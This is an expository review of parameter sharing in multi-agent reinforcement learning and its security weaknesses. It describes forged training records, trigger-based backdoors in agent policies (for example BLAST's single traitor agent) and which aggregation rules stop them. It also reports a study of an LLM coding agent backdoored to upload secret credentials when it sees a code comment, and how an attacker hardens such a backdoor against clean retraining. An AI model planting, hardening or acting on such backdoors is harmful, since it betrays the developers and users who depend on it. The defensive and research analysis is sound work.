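*Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Terry, Grammel and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea back to the policy shared by Tan's hunters. Gupta and colleagues applied it to neural networks in 2017. *Parameter Sharing Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Multi Agent Driving Behaviors* (2018) reports that they built shared-network versions of three standard algorithms, and that the one based on trust region policy optimisation, a policy gradient method, scaled well to larger groups.

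Training one network takes much less computation than training many, but every agent then behaves the same way in the same situation. The usual remedy is an agent identifier, a tag that the trainer adds to each observation. "Shelf ahead" becomes "shelf ahead, agent 3", so no two agents ever give the network the same input. Terry and colleagues proved that one policy can then contain every agent's best policy, though the proof doesn't show that training will find it.

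In practice training often falls short. Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, compared four arrangements. The table shows the best total reward in three tasks, where higher is better:

| Task | Separate networks | One network | One network with identifiers | One network per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding landmarks, 30 agents of five types | −401 | −1,438 | −547 | −372 |
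| Warehouse, 16 robots of two types | 0.3 | 1.0 | 21.3 | 32.3 |
| StarCraft battle, ten units of three types | 72 | 129 | 168 | 179 |

Separate networks failed in the warehouse, probably because rewards there are rare and each robot learned only from its own rewards. In the landmark task, each agent has to reach the landmark of its own colour, and one shared network with agent identifiers did worse as the number of colours grew. A wider network didn't solve this. Christianos and colleagues conclude that agents with different goals interfere with each other's learning when they train the same weights.

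Their own method, selective parameter sharing, gives each group of similar agents its own network. Before training, the agents act at random, and a separate model learns to predict each agent's next observation and reward from its current observation, its action and a short code that stands for the agent. Agents that end up with similar codes share a network. In the tests, the groups matched the agents' true types. A later method by Li, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive parameter sharing for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, keeps a single network but assigns each type of agent its own region of it.

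### How far a false record reaches

Suppose ten agents train one shared network on equal numbers of experience tuples, and one agent forges its share. The next update changes the weights for everyone, and all ten agents act on the error at their next step. The honest agents have no separate copy of the network that could reveal the change. If each agent instead trained its own network on its own experience, the forged tuples would affect only the attacker's network.

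Splitting the agents into groups limits how far the error spreads, but it also gives the attacker a larger share of its group's data. In the earlier example with two actions worth 10 and 8, an attacker had to forge more than a sixth of the records of each action to reverse the agent's choice. One attacker among ten agents supplies 10% of the records, which is too few. If the trainer splits the agents into two groups of five, the attacker supplies 20% of its group's records, which is enough to mislead that group.

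With selective sharing, an attacker might also influence which group it joins. The trainer sorts agents by the records they produce before training, so the attacker could imitate the records of the group it wants to harm.

Identifiers probably contain only part of the damage. If the policy were a table with a separate entry for each agent and observation, false records from agent 7 would change only agent 7's entries. But in a neural network, the same hidden layers process every agent's input. The interference between honest agents suggests that false records from one agent would affect the others too, but none of these studies tested this.

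The trainer could bring back some of the protection of separate networks by computing a separate gradient from each agent's records and filtering the gradients, as a federated server does. This would work best for agents with the same role, since their honest gradients differ less.

Honest agents can also disturb one another through a shared network. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026), 900 agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours, using one network and one replay buffer. Cooperation collapsed when the agents explored more. Splitting them at random into ten groups, each with its own network, consistently eased the collapse. Giving the network a measure of training progress as an input did too, so sharing wasn't the only cause. Random exploration is also a much weaker disturbance than deliberately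 false records.

### Hidden triggers in a policy

An attacker who can influence a network's weights may prefer a backdoor to general damage. *PolicyGuard* (2026) defines a backdoored policy by two modes:

π(s) = π_fail(s) if the trigger is present, and π_win(s) otherwise

Here π_win is a normal, well-trained policy and π_fail is one trained to lose. The target behaviour can also be a specific action. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) distinguishes instant triggers, such as a 3×3-pixel patch in the corner of an image, from sequential ones, such as four particular actions in a row. In *BACKDOORL* (2021), the trigger is a series of moves by an opponent, so the attacker doesn't have to tamper with the victim's observations.

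The average reward stays high because ordinary tests rarely contain the trigger. If a team wins 93.7% of its battles normally and 3.1% when the trigger appears, it still wins 92.8% overall when one test battle in a hundred contains the trigger. Inspecting the weights doesn't reveal the backdoor either.

### One backdoored agent in a team

The figures in that example come from the attack in *BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025). The attacker retrains one member of a trained cooperative team and leaves the other members' networks frozen. In most of the StarCraft tests, the trigger was an enemy unit making a fixed sequence of moves at set distances from the backdoored agent over five time steps. The agent then misbehaved for 20 or 40 steps, depending on the map.

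To train this behaviour, the attacker inserted the trigger into 2% to 5% of training episodes and replaced the agent's reward during the attack period. The new reward had two equally weighted parts. One rose as the teammates' observations came closer to a situation in which the team had previously done very badly. The other counted how many teammates chose a different next action than they would have if the agent had behaved normally, which the attacker determined by running the simulator twice from the same point.

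The table shows the share of battles won by teams trained with three common algorithms:

| Team and algorithm | Clean team | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight agents, VDN | 95.6% | 93.7% | 3.1% |
| Eight agents, MAPPO | 97.5% | 91.6% | 18.4% |
| Five agents, QMIX | 95.9% | 92.8% | 1.9% |
| Three agents, QMIX | 98.3% | 95.2% | 0% |

The backdoored agent harms its teammates through its behaviour, without changing their weights. In the recorded battles, it left the fight but stayed within sight, and some teammates moved to bad positions in response. The others stopped concentrating their fire, and the enemy killed them. BLAST is therefore strong evidence that one compromised network can defeat a team, but it provides no evidence on whether a backdoor spreads to other networks.

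Fang and colleagues didn't test how a team does when one member simply stops fighting. In the team of three, that alone might explain many of the losses. A result from the team of eight partly answers the question. When the attacker used only the second part of the reward, the win rate fell by just 16.4%, compared with 96.7% for both parts. The attack needed to steer the teammates towards failure, because distracting them for a moment was not enough.

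Fang and colleagues also tried three detectors. Activation clustering and spectral signatures look for unusual patterns in a network's internal activity, and both failed to separate 950 poisoned samples from 28,000 clean ones. The third, BIRD, searches for an input that acts like a trigger and checks whether the reward drops sharply. It caught two of nine backdoored models. Fang and colleagues attribute the failures to the delay, because the agent misbehaves after the trigger has ended and the detectors are designed to catch misbehavior while the trigger is present.

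These results don't rule out detectors that cover longer periods. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) proposes a planning-based defence against triggers that consist of several actions, while PolicyGuard and BehaviorGuard monitor a policy as it runs.

### Averaging a backdoor into other agents' weights

Backdoors can survive weight averaging better than general damage to the policy can. When a malicious agent distorts the policy in ordinary situations, the honest agents partly correct it by training on their own rewards. But they never meet the backdoor's trigger during training, so their rewards don't correct the response to it.

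An attacker can therefore draw the other agents towards its own response, as the agent that refused to average did. If one of ten agents always gives the target action a probability of 1 when the trigger is present, and the others start at 0, the others reach about 0.9 after 22 rounds of averaging. This assumes that training on ordinary situations doesn't change the response to the trigger. In a neural network it usually does somewhat, which could slow the attack. Taking the median instead of the mean would stop the attack in this example, because nine of the ten values start at 0.

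*Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning* tested three backdoor attacks on a simulated highway, with two malicious agents among ten. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded under different aggregation rules:

| Rule | BACKDOORL | BadRL | MARNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 89% | 82% | 90% |
| Median | 6% | 10% | 6% |
| Trimmed mean | 56% | 8% | 9% |
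| Krum | 78% | 3% | 63% |
| FedPG-BR | 7% | 9% | 5% |

This is the most direct evidence that a few agents can pass a backdoor into a network the whole group uses, and that filtering can prevent it. The details are less convincing. The median stops the first attack, but the trimmed mean, a similar rule, lets it through more than half the time, and it's hard to see why. Under plain averaging, the share of drives without a collision fell from 100% to between 14% and 27%. If those drives contained no trigger, an ordinary test would have exposed the attacks.

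Several attackers can also divide a backdoor among themselves. *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Gao, Zou and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a maze. One attacker learns as if the left half of the shortest path were blocked, and another as if the right half were. Each policy looks nearly normal, but an honest agent that learns from both avoids the path. The general method splits the trigger into components that affect different features of the state, and each attacker trains on one component.

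Under the theorem behind this method, the averaged policy differs from the planned backdoor by at most 2LB, where L limits how sharply the policy can change from one state to another and B limits the size of the states. If ordinary states obey the same size limit, a policy that ignores the trigger completely also satisfies this bound, so the theorem doesn't show that the backdoor works.

The experiments are more persuasive because scores in the Atari games Breakout and Seaquest dropped clearly when the trigger appeared, about as much as with an ordinary backdoor. But Gao and colleagues did not run a detector, so the claim that fragments are harder to find is plausible but untested.

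### Backdoors in downloaded policies

Sharing can also happen just once, when a user downloads a trained policy. *PNAct* (2025) describes a user who downloads one from a third-party platform and either deploys it directly or trains it further.

A downloaded policy can plant a backdoor in a user's agent even if the user never copies the policy's weights. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the agent trains against a downloaded opponent that makes only legal moves. The opponent occasionally does nothing for four steps, which is the trigger. If the agent responds with the target behaviour, such as doing nothing for four steps itself, the opponent starts losing on purpose. The agent then earns more reward and learns to respond to the trigger that way.

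When the trigger had a 3% chance of starting, the attack worked best in the game Boxing on a network with memory, where the learner responded to 91.3% of triggers. The learner's score fell from 82.6 to 13.1 against an opponent that spent 30% of its steps on the trigger. Networks without memory were harder to attack, with success rates between 31% and 67%.

The attack that Liu and colleagues describe as stealthy is easier to notice at higher settings, because the learner's normal score drops further. In Pong, that score was 18.9 without an attack, 15.3 at the 3% setting and 12.2 at 5%. The opponent also needs extra program code to track its score and switch between strategies, and an inspection might find that code.

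This experiment shows a backdoor passing from one agent to another, though through play rather than shared weights. The backdoor also persisted in the game Surround, where 128,000 further training steps against normal opponents lowered the trigger's success rate only from 83.2% to 69.5%.

### Persistence under further training

The most detailed study of persistence concerns language models that fix software. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a backdoor that makes a model upload a file of secret credentials when it sees a certain comment in the code. They then trained the model first on clean examples and then by reinforcement learning with GRPO. The table shows how often the trigger worked in 100 tests. In the hardened version, the attacker had trained the backdoor further before release.

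| Model | After planting | After clean examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion parameters | 100% | 7% | 8% |
| 7 billion, hardened | not given | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion, hardened | not given | 37% | 36% |

Clean examples removed much of the backdoor, but reinforcement learning removed almost none of what was left. A simple approximation helps to explain how the attacker can harden it. Let the backdoor loss be low when the trigger works reliably. After one clean training step with learning rate η,

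new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η (g_backdoor · g_clean)

where the two g's are the gradients of the backdoor loss and of the clean training loss. If they point in opposing directions, their product is negative and clean training weakens the backdoor. The attacker therefore starts from a very low backdoor loss and adjusts the weights so that the two gradients conflict less. It can do this with its own clean examples, without seeing the developer's data.

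The 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7% of the tasks in a standard software test before the attack and only 6.7% after the backdoor was added, so a developer who knew the original score would easily have noticed the change. The same comparison would have revealed nothing about the smaller model, which solved none of the tasks even before the attack.

Zhan and colleagues studied one model that a developer inherits and then trains alone. When agents keep exchanging weights, an attacker could replant the backdoor every round, but a median or similar filter might remove it. The federated and decentralised experiments didn't measure how long a backdoor survives after the malicious agents leave.
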